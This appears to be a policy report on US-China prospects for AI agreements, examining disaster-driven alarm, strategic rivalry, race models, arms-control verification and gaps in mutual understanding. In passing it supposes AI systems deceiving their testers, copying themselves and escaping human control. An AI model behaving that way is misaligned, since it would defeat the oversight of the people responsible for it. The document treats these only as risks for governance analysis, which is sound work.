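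The two conventions did not regulate how countries build or run reactors. A binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants came only in 1994, and it relies on governments reviewing one another's reports. The superpowers gave up almost nothing by accepting a duty to warn, and neither gained an advantage. On the ladder of cooperation, that duty belongs on the rung for incident warnings, with the channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026. Chernobyl supports the idea that a disaster can quickly produce a warning agreement, but it offers little evidence about whether one can produce limits.

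### COVID-19

COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*. It struck both the United States and China, and relations between them got worse. Trump called it the "Chinese virus". A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. In 2020 Trump began to withdraw the United States from the World Health Organization (WHO), accusing it of deferring to China. The two governments were already fighting a trade war, so the virus did not create their rivalry, but the shared disaster did not soften it either.

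After the SARS outbreak of 2003, WHO members revised the International Health Regulations to require prompt reporting of possible international emergencies, but they were not negotiating a broader pandemic treaty when COVID-19 appeared. In December 2021, almost two years into the pandemic, they decided to negotiate one, and they adopted it in May 2025 without the United States.

One defence of the visible-harm explanation is that COVID-19 was the wrong sort of event. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that it does not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, since it was not sudden, experts had expected it, and the harm was not confined to one place. But they also found that it profoundly affected what Congress and the news media discussed. The pandemic therefore drew the attention that the explanation requires, and the two rivals still reached no agreement. And if slow, widespread harms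 don't count, many of the harms people fear from AI won't count either, including an engineered pandemic.

A better defence is that Chernobyl was easier to attribute than COVID-19. The fallout was traced to a Soviet reactor, whereas scientists and governments still dispute whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. The 1986 conventions also dealt with future accidents and did not address who should pay for Chernobyl. In 2020 Washington and Beijing argued largely about the past, and a government that expects an investigation to end in a demand for compensation has good reason to withhold data.

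An AI disaster could easily resemble COVID-19 in this respect. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that after an AI-assisted pandemic, investigators would have to establish where the pathogen came from and whether AI had made a real difference. The evidence might be conversations spread across several accounts and models, and AI companies may have deleted those conversations or prefer to conceal them.

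### What AI incidents do to opinion

Very little research measures whether AI incidents change support for international limits. Pollsters have mostly asked how much support there is. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. It found that 84% thought Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% wanted companies to prove that they could control an AI smarter than people before building one. The institute reports that Democrats and Republicans differed by only a few points.

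These voters didn't need a catastrophe to persuade them. But it is easy to say yes to a pollster, and the figures don't show how many people would keep that view if they thought China might pull ahead. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a survey of 2,000 American adults, comes closer to answering that question. Respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important and viewed Chinese dominance very unfavourably. Yet when they chose among six kinds of organisation to manage advanced systems, they preferred multinational and public-private partnerships. Many Americans apparently want both national dominance and shared control, and an incident could strengthen either wish.

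Experiments could help to separate the two, but the existing ones are very small. In one, about 40 Americans imagined being president and had to decide whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. The exercise did not significantly change their attitudes to cooperation. However, a study with so few participants could have detected only a very large effect, and imagining a crisis is a poor test of how people would respond to living through one, such as a week without electricity.

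There is even less evidence about the people who would negotiate. A forecaster who built on Guest's work estimated a 44% chance that American policy elites were already having a risk awareness moment, and a somewhat more than 50% chance that Chinese elites were. If informed observers can't tell whether such a moment is under way, it will be hard to show that one is necessary. A 2021 survey for the Lloyd's Register Foundation found that 56% of Chinese respondents considered AI beneficial and 13% harmful, but it did not ask about catastrophe.

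Most American voters already tell pollsters that they favour strict rules, so a disaster may not have to change their minds. It would have to make them care enough about AI to vote on it, and make politicians more afraid of doing nothing than of falling behind.

### When a disaster makes agreement harder

A serious AI attack on power or water supplies would probably come during a wider confrontation between states. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that the public would then direct its anger at the attacking country, and few people would have energy left to think about how companies develop AI. Defenders of the visible-harm explanation can reply that this applies only to attacks by governments, since neither side could blame its rival for an accident or an attack by a criminal gang. That is only partly right, because a state could still blame its rival if the criminals used a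 model built there, and Bessent already treats attackers' use of Chinese models as a reason to race. Still, both superpowers signed the conventions after Chernobyl, even though the accident was plainly the fault of one of them.

Governments may also respond to a disaster by building more AI. After a large cyberattack, they would want AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and after a pandemic, to help with the medical response. Military demonstrations are even less likely to produce restraint, since a general who sees one drone defeat ten others will probably want to buy it. Governments can arm and negotiate at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1962. But the agreements they reached in 1963 left them free to keep building weapons, so their example is evidence that rivals can agree on hotlines, and much weaker evidence that they can agree to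 limit development.

Secrecy is a related danger. A company that finds its model deceiving testers has a commercial reason to keep quiet, and its government may have a military one. The Soviet attempt to hide Chernobyl failed because radiation set off detectors in Sweden, but a dangerous model that never leaves its laboratory emits no such signal for a foreign government to detect.

Small harms may become normal. In 2015 a cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little impression outside the security field, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*. Elmore expects the typical AI incident to be confusing, with AI as one of several possible causes, and thinks people will worry less about the next one. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that a divided news audience makes this worse, because people can reinterpret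 or dismiss a warning before it registers.

However, DeLeo and colleagues cite research which found that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, which instead open as governments accumulate experience of a problem. Nuclear fallout fits that pattern. No single test forced the superpowers to stop, but scientists kept finding radioactive material in food and campaigners kept talking about it. A series of small AI incidents might work the same way if somebody kept a credible public record of them and explained what they had in common.

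Timing is the hardest problem because, as Guest observes, an AI system able to cause a limited catastrophe may not be far from one able to cause an unlimited one. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, expresses doubt that the world would respond well even to a large, unambiguous warning, and suggests that it might do no better than it did with COVID-19.

Near misses and fiction might alarm people before any visible harm occurs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among productions that mobilised the public without any new disaster. But anyone who argues this way is no longer claiming that visible harm must come first, only that alarm must, since harm is just one way to cause alarm.

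Diplomats can also save time by drafting agreements in advance. The hotline, the test ban and the Chernobyl conventions were each signed or adopted five to ten months after the event that prompted them. All of them built on earlier texts, and none required inspectors. Guest estimated that an agreement on AI training limits that foreign inspectors could check would take four years. If both countries became alarmed in January 2027, they would sign in early 2031, or between 2029 and 2035 using the full interval of the estimate.

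## The case that strategic rivalry is the obstacle

Oliver Guest thought the United States and China would probably fail to agree on strict AI limits even if both were thoroughly alarmed about AI. The strategic-rivalry explanation is that each country's alarm about AI competes with its alarm about the other's government.

### Relative gains and the security dilemma

Adversaries negotiating an agreement want its shared benefits, but each also wants to finish in the stronger position. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with identifying this trade-off. In 1988, the political scientist Joseph Grieco made the related argument that a state may reject a deal even when it is certain its partner will comply, because the partner would gain more and could later use that advantage against it. By this reasoning, good monitoring is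 not enough to secure cooperation, because it addresses only the fear of cheating, which many scholars then considered the main obstacle.

Grieco's formula for how much a state values a deal is U = V − k(W − V), where V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between those gains. Suppose an AI agreement is worth 10 to the United States and 14 to China. If k is 0, the United States values the agreement at 10 and signs. If k is 3, it values the agreement at 10 − (3 × 4) = −2 and refuses, even though it would gain 10 from signing. Grieco expected k to be higher between long-term adversaries than between allies.

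In 1991, Duncan Snidal narrowed the claim by showing that concern for relative gains matters most when there are only two states and weakens as more take part. Robert Powell argued the same year that it depends on whether a state could turn its extra gain into military force. The concern probably still applies to AI, since two countries are well ahead of the rest and both expect to use the technology in war.

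Grieco's argument is about what states get from a deal, while the security dilemma is about what they do without one. Each arms in response to the other, and both can end up in more danger even if neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis explained in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and a state can't tell its rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

### Why AI makes both problems worse

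AI clearly meets the condition that defensive and offensive preparations look the same. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into a rival's networks, and an outsider looking at the data centre can't tell which. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. Governments would like to curb the military competition without losing the civilian benefits. A limit on battleships costs the civilian economy almost nothing, whereas a limit on general-purpose AI might also hold back medicine and software.

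It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews fears that AI could help states invent biological weapons or find the submarines and mobile missile launchers on which nuclear deterrence depends. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts. Governments can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two rivals may disagree about which is ahead, and both may expect to win a war.

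A lead in AI might also grow by itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that once AI systems can do most AI research, better systems will produce their successors faster, so the leading country will pull further ahead. It could then develop weapons and defences that its rival could not match. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". To anyone who believes this, a limit that sets their country back six months looks close to surrender, and k in Grieco's formula becomes very large.

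The lead did not seem to be growing in the first half of 2026. In May Geopolitechs collected several estimates of how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about seven months, US government testers put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind, and most studies found the gap narrowing. People who expect a lead to compound can reply that it will do so only after AI has taken over most AI research. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived even then.

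### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to examine how rivalry affects the care that developers take. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

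Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which differ by Δ. The leading team wants to be as careful as it can without losing the race, so it has to work out what the follower would do.

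1. If the follower concedes, the leader wins. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e. Conceding is therefore worth s(1 − e).
2. To overtake, the follower has to make up for its lower capability by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of about s − Δ, and it values that success at 1. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − Δ.
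3. The follower concedes if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ. Multiplying out and cancelling s from both sides leaves se ≤ Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

The highest level of safety the leader can choose without the follower trying to overtake is therefore s = Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity. If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s = Δ/e) | Chance of disaster (1 − s) |
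|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader accepts a three-in-four chance of disaster because the follower would overtake a more careful leader. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, for example, the follower would get a payoff of 0.1 by conceding and about 0.3 by overtaking. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level, and halving the lead halves it.

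American officials who want to stay well ahead of China can find support in this model, and so can anyone who thinks reducing hostility should come first. The model doesn't show which approach would work better, because nobody can measure enmity, and a policy that changes the lead may also change the enmity. It also assumes a single winner and a single moment of victory. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, at which a team would rather see a disaster than its rival's success. A trailing team that felt this way would rather race with no precautions than concede.

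### How information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also compared the risk of disaster when teams know more or less about one another. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster in their model is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

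Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that knows nothing has to choose its precautions for an average race, while a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut them. But public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows every team's capability.

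In later race models by Nicholas Emery-Xu and co-authors and by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, the danger depends on further conditions, which is a reason not to assume that secrecy or a wide lead is safe in every race. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

The United States and China are already close to the case where capabilities are public knowledge, since anyone can compare their released models on the same tests. Keeping quiet about capabilities would achieve little unless companies also stopped releasing their best models. The result applies only to information about capabilities. If two laboratories told each other how they prevent a model from escaping their control, both could become safer, provided the explanation didn't reveal which of them was ahead.

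### Inspections that reveal too much

If rivals wanted to slow down together, each would need to know that the other had done so. Agreements to hold back together are uncommon even for ordinary weapons. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Yet the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who cut their spending together could keep the same balance of power for less money.

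In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control is rare partly because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

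An agreement therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough for one side to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side becomes vulnerable. On a hypothetical scale of openness from 0 to 100, if the United States needs at least 60 to trust a limit and China can't safely go above 40, no deal is possible. If China could accept up to 70, any level from 60 to 70 would work.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether each was complying, however hostile or ambitious the states were and however tempting it was to cheat. Each would see the other's cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal, so neither would lose anything by trying.

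They found the trade-off in three different settings, which together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The first is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The places inspectors most needed to see included the palaces where Saddam lived, and the agency responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

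The great powers' arms negotiations in the 1920s and 1930s offer a closer parallel with AI. They agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see, but failed to limit air forces. Commercial aircraft factories could switch quickly to bombers, and the British government noted "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". Inspectors could have policed that line, as they had in Germany after 1918, but Britain did not want foreigners to discover how few military supplies it had. The great powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles and aircraft, including civilian ones, which would have been easy to check but would have meant giving up much of their modern economies.

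For arms control, AI looks more like aircraft than battleships. A total ban on large training runs would be easier to check than a ban on dangerous ones, but states would have to give up far more. Besides evidence of compliance, the sites inspectors would have to visit hold the model itself, the methods used to train it, customers' data and perhaps military work.

Chinese experts describe the need for both verification and secrecy in almost the same way. According to Geopolitechs, some fear that joint testing could become a channel for gathering intelligence on Chinese companies. They would probably find any inspection of a model's internals unacceptable, but promises about a model that outsiders couldn't examine would be hard to verify. Unless technical checks can show compliance without revealing anything else, there may be no level of openness that is both acceptable and sufficient for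 verification.

Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was mostly from what officials said about it. This weakens their evidence, because an official who opposes an agreement for other reasons can always cite the risk of spying. Their account of warships and aircraft is more persuasive because the same governments, in the same years, accepted limits on warships but refused them on aircraft.

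### What each side suspects

Some Chinese observers think America proposes negotiations and guardrails that restrain others when its technological lead is small, but relies on pressure and restrictions when the lead is overwhelming, according to Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries. These observers see American proposals on AI safety as a way to hold China back. Chinese experts also ask why the American government, if it is so worried about frontier AI, does not start by regulating its own companies more strictly.

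American interests give some support to this suspicion. If Washington made companies submit their most capable models for review before release, those companies would slow down and Chinese ones would catch up. Geopolitechs expects this to create strong pressure in Washington for China to adopt similar checks. But a government sincerely afraid of AI would want the same thing, since it would not want to slow down alone, so the proposal is weak evidence of motive. A better test is whether Washington accepts the restriction for itself, and Trump's reluctance in September 2026 to add guardrails at home was discouraging.

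Many Chinese observers also doubt that an American promise would last. Congress or the next president could abandon an agreement, and some analysts fear that a future administration could use China's concessions as evidence that China had failed to comply. The worry is reasonable, because the United States has twice withdrawn from arms agreements with Moscow since 2018.

The corresponding American argument is that talks would give a rival time to catch up. If Chinese models are seven months behind, a seven-month pause that China ignored would erase the American lead. Even if China paused too, its companies could use the time to study American methods, and its chip industry could keep improving. Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a deal only "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win", when Beijing would have no better choice. Meanwhile, the United States could use part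 of its lead to work on safety.

In the race model, a leader who is further ahead can be more careful. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on how China and the American government behave. China would have to watch the United States approach a decisive advantage without attacking, then either give in to intimidation or lose a war without doing more harm than Americans would accept. The American government would also have to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would.

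The argument about buying time is also a much stronger objection to limits than to talks. The Geneva meeting lasted seven hours and did not delay any American model. A government that refuses to talk because it fears losing its lead must believe either that talks lead quickly to limits, which the record since 2023 does not suggest, or that its own officials will give away secrets.

### Export controls

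The dispute over chips reflects suspicions on both sides. Training and running frontier models takes large numbers of advanced processors, most of which American companies design and a Taiwanese company manufactures. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale to China of these processors and the machines for making them. The rules also applied to foreign companies that used American technology, which involved Japan and the Netherlands in the dispute. Later rules covered more kinds of chip and many more Chinese companies.

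Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, but the Trump administration restricted that too in April 2025. The administration later loosened the controls more than once, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its more powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. China responded to the controls with its own restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, which manufacturers need for products such as electric cars.

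Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that US export controls have blocked progress towards an international safety regime and will continue to do so. No set of rules can work without China, and China has little reason to join a regime led by a government that is trying to slow it down. Washington has also blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for their experts to attend international conferences. Triolo adds that the controls weakened their own effect by encouraging China to build its own chip industry.

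Defenders of the chip controls answer that chips are the one part of AI that is easy to restrict, because only a handful of factories make advanced ones, while a model is a file that can be sent abroad in minutes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. If so, the controls were helping to preserve the American lead.

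Both arguments could be right under the race model, because a wider lead makes the race safer only if enmity grows by a smaller proportion. As a made-up example, suppose the controls increased the American lead from 0.1 to 0.15. If they also raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.25 to about 0.19. If enmity rose only to 0.5, the leader's safety would increase to 0.3.

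The controls have not prevented talks or joint statements, so Triolo's claim that they block all progress is too strong. They were already more than a year old when both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, and they were still in force when Biden and Xi agreed on their statement on nuclear weapons. China complained about the controls at the Geneva talks but still attended. They are a more plausible obstacle to limits on AI development, because China would be agreeing to restrict its own development while the United States was still restricting it too.

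### Rivals that signed anyway

The most serious problem for the strategic-rivalry explanation is that rivals have accepted limits on things they cared about. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1972 and 1987, when each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other, and the United States and China did so in 2015. The agreements differed in what was exchanged, how compliance was checked, and how well they lasted.

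In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the ABM Treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 launchers on land and the United States 1,054. The United States accepted the lower number because it was ahead in bombers and in missiles that carried several warheads each, but the Senate then demanded equal limits in any future treaty.

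Neither side let inspectors in under SALT I. A similar American proposal, the Freeze of 1964, had failed because inspections seemed necessary and neither superpower really wanted them. According to Coe and Vaynman, SALT I was possible because each side could now count the other's silos by satellite. Both countries largely kept to the limits, even after the agreement expired in 1977. But satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and SALT I did not restrict warhead numbers, so both sides added thousands more.

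The **1987 INF Treaty** on intermediate-range nuclear forces went much further. Both countries gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States. Satellites weren't enough to verify compliance this time, because the missiles were small and their launchers could move at night.

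The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to walk around American factories, and the CIA recommended having no inspections at all. The negotiators eventually agreed on a narrower system of visits to missile sites and permanent monitoring outside one factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving was of the banned type without revealing the details of a similar missile that the treaty allowed.

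Soviet leaders had changed their minds about inspections too. They concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that letting Americans see these problems would hardly affect the balance of power. The treaty lasted three decades. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew.

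In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. They also agreed to respond to each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to hold regular meetings of ministers. The agreement didn't restrict ordinary spying. The United States said it didn't steal secrets for its companies in any case, so it gave up little except the sanctions it had been preparing. There were no inspectors, so each government relied on its own intelligence services and reports from private security companies to check compliance.

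One of those companies, FireEye, found in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in 2014, so the understanding can't have been its only cause. In May that year American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. By 2018, during a trade war between the two countries, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

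These three cases rule out the simplest version of the rivalry explanation, that rivals never accept limits. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that states have reached agreements in good times and bad, and that it matters more for negotiators to see a benefit for the other side than to trust it. They cite SALT I as a product of good relations and the INF Treaty as an agreement the superpowers negotiated amid tension. The INF Treaty is a slightly weak example of this, because by the time it was signed, Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for more than two years and relations were improving quickly.

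Cheating did not end cooperation either. The Soviet Union violated SALT II, a later agreement, by developing a new missile and encrypting test data it was supposed to share, but the United States still negotiated the INF Treaty. According to *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of Vaynman's book from CSIS, a Washington research institute, uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics can even lead states to protect themselves through agreements, some with light monitoring and others with heavy monitoring. Doubts about the next American president could therefore give China a reason to seek a written agreement.

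Rivalry had a large effect on what these agreements covered, even though it did not prevent them. The superpowers limited launchers when they could count them from space, and they accepted inspectors when the inspectors would see little beyond what they came to check. All three agreements also left the rivals free to keep competing through extra warheads, missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and espionage by governments. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, adds that successful limits have usually served several purposes at once, including gaining an advantage.

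The 2015 understanding is the closest of the three to an AI agreement, because it involved the United States and China and a technology that satellites can't see. It was also the least reliable, and it required much less than a limit on AI would, since China had to give up only one kind of theft, not slow down an entire industry.

### Whether there is a race

Everything so far assumes that the two governments are competing to build the most powerful AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes this in his 2026 essay "The most dangerous fiction". The essay concludes, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these people may sincerely believe the story, and others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying has come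 from technology companies, which can use the threat of China to argue against regulation.

Rendall and colleagues agree that it is far from clear that a race is under way. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than during the nuclear arms race, and China does not talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since a government determined to win would hardly have allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

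This evidence is limited, because a government racing in secret would also say little in public, and an American president can want to win a race and still give in to a company that wants to sell chips. Some Chinese companies have the ambition that their government does not express. Amadori and colleagues point out that Alibaba's chief executive has called artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) the company's main objective. Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepts that a leading country might eventually be able to make its advantage permanent. The dispute is therefore mostly about what China is trying to do now.

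But a mistaken belief in a race can start a real one, through a security dilemma. If American officials believe that China is racing, they will speed up their own programmes and restrict China's. Chinese officials will then see a rival trying to dominate them and speed up too, which will seem to prove the Americans right. Triolo thought in 2025 that this was already happening.

Whether the two countries could stop racing depends partly on how bad a race would be for the winner. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how people who favour racing see the choice. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

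Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. A race would make it more likely that AI escapes human control or that a frightened rival starts a war, and the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Then a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, because 3 is more than 2.5. A country that expects its rival to race will still race, because 2 is more than 0. With the new payoffs, the two governments could avoid a race without becoming less hostile, but only if each had good reason to believe that the other would hold back.

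## The case that mutual understanding is missing

The revised payoffs for an AI race are 3 each if both countries hold back, 2 each if both race, and 2.5 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one races. A government's best choice then depends on p, the probability that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is above 0.8. If both governments put p at 0.6, they will race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred to hold back and get 3.

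The two countries in this example have interests that already allow a deal, and they lack only accurate beliefs about each other. According to the mutual-understanding explanation, the United States and China are in roughly this position.

### Four gaps

Rival states may mean different things by "AI safety", know little about each other's safeguards, misread each other's motives, or disagree about how large the risks are.

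The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese regulators apply it to political content as well as to dangerous technology. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote a standard from TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards. The standard warns companies about content that incites "the subversion of state power" and tells them to suspend users who make illegal or "unhealthy" requests three times in a row or five times in a day. It also urges caution with models that can deceive people or copy themselves, so the Chinese meaning includes the dangers that worry Americans. But political requirements are increasingly part of China's technical standards for generative AI, according to research cited in Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026).

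Suppose China and the United States promise to test every advanced model for safety before its release. Chinese testers check whether the model insults the Communist Party, and American testers check whether it can break into a bank. Both governments have kept their promise without learning what they wanted to know. Members of Congress might also denounce the deal as an endorsement of censorship, and a useful agreement on testing for biological weapons would then fail because the two countries mean different things by "safety".

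Rival states can also miss a deal because they don't know about each other's safeguards. Sheehan says that each country's approach to regulation is "often wildly misunderstood from afar". China makes companies register and test many of their models, and its rules, which began with online content, now also cover companion chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). An American official who believes that Chinese companies do no testing would reject a deal in which each country maintains its own tests, even if China was already running them.

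Governments can also misread each other's motives. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that ahead of the talks planned for 2026, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that discussions of AI safety could become another attempt to contain China. If American officials, afraid for their own power grid, proposed that both countries delay models with strong hacking abilities, Chinese officials might see the proposal as a way to protect the American lead and ask for chips in return. The Americans might then conclude that China never cared about safety. Such misreadings could be more dangerous in a crisis. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, fears that one government could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

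Finally, officials may understand each other and still disagree about the size of a risk. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety in November 2025. It ranked the loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. A government that considers a danger remote won't do much to avert it. This counts as a failure of understanding only if better evidence would change the government's estimate. Suppose Chinese officials put the chance of a disaster at one in 10,000, but would raise it to one in 100 if they saw the results of American companies' tests. Then a deal both sides would want is out of reach until someone shares those results.

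These gaps need different remedies. A glossary could settle most disputes about meaning, and exchanging documents could show each country what rules the other has. Joint research might narrow a disagreement about risk. Motives are the hardest to establish, because a government that wanted to hold its rival back would describe its intentions in the same words as one that sincerely feared the risks.

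### What the documents and the experts share

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in what each country tells its own companies and citizens. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations, which governments write for foreign audiences. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and tagged 241 Chinese passages and 189 American ones by the risk or kind of rule they concerned, using an adapted version of a Georgetown University classification. Two of the researchers independently judged how closely the countries agreed on each topic, then resolved their own disagreements by discussion.

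| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; tests that simulate attacks |
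| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agree most on measures that would require them to give up the least. The overlap is weak on disclosure, risk assessment and limits on computing power, all of which would matter for an agreement to restrict AI development. The results therefore support talks about testing much more than talks about limits.

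China and the United States also differ more on dangerous capabilities than the "moderate" rating suggests. When CAICT evaluated models in 2024, it tested for hazardous chemicals under the heading of "content security", which also covered gambling and pornography, and checked whether a model would produce forbidden text. Under American policy, the test was whether a model made it easier to build a weapon than it would be with the internet alone. Only the American kind of test is designed to catch a model that helps somebody rescue a failed laboratory experiment without writing anything forbidden. TC260 did mention AI-designed chemical and biological weapons in one version of a standard in 2024, but dropped the reference from a later draft.

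Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure how consistently they coded the passages. Their American evidence is also dated, since it relies heavily on a 2023 Biden executive order that Trump has rescinded. The ease of the research also slightly weakens the mutual-understanding explanation. The documents were public, and a small team analysed them in about three months. Either government could do the same, so if officials still don't know the other side's published rules, they probably have little interest in learning them.

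Wasil and Durgin compared public statements about the most extreme AI risks by officials, senior academics and company leaders. Computer scientists at Peking University had written that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University had compared AI to uranium and radium, which humanity might have been better off not discovering. Four US senators had warned that AI could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

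Wasil and Durgin deliberately searched for statements that acknowledged such dangers. Their evidence can therefore show that both countries have worried experts, but not how common or powerful those experts are. They described the Chinese scholars who feared for humanity's existence as an influential minority.

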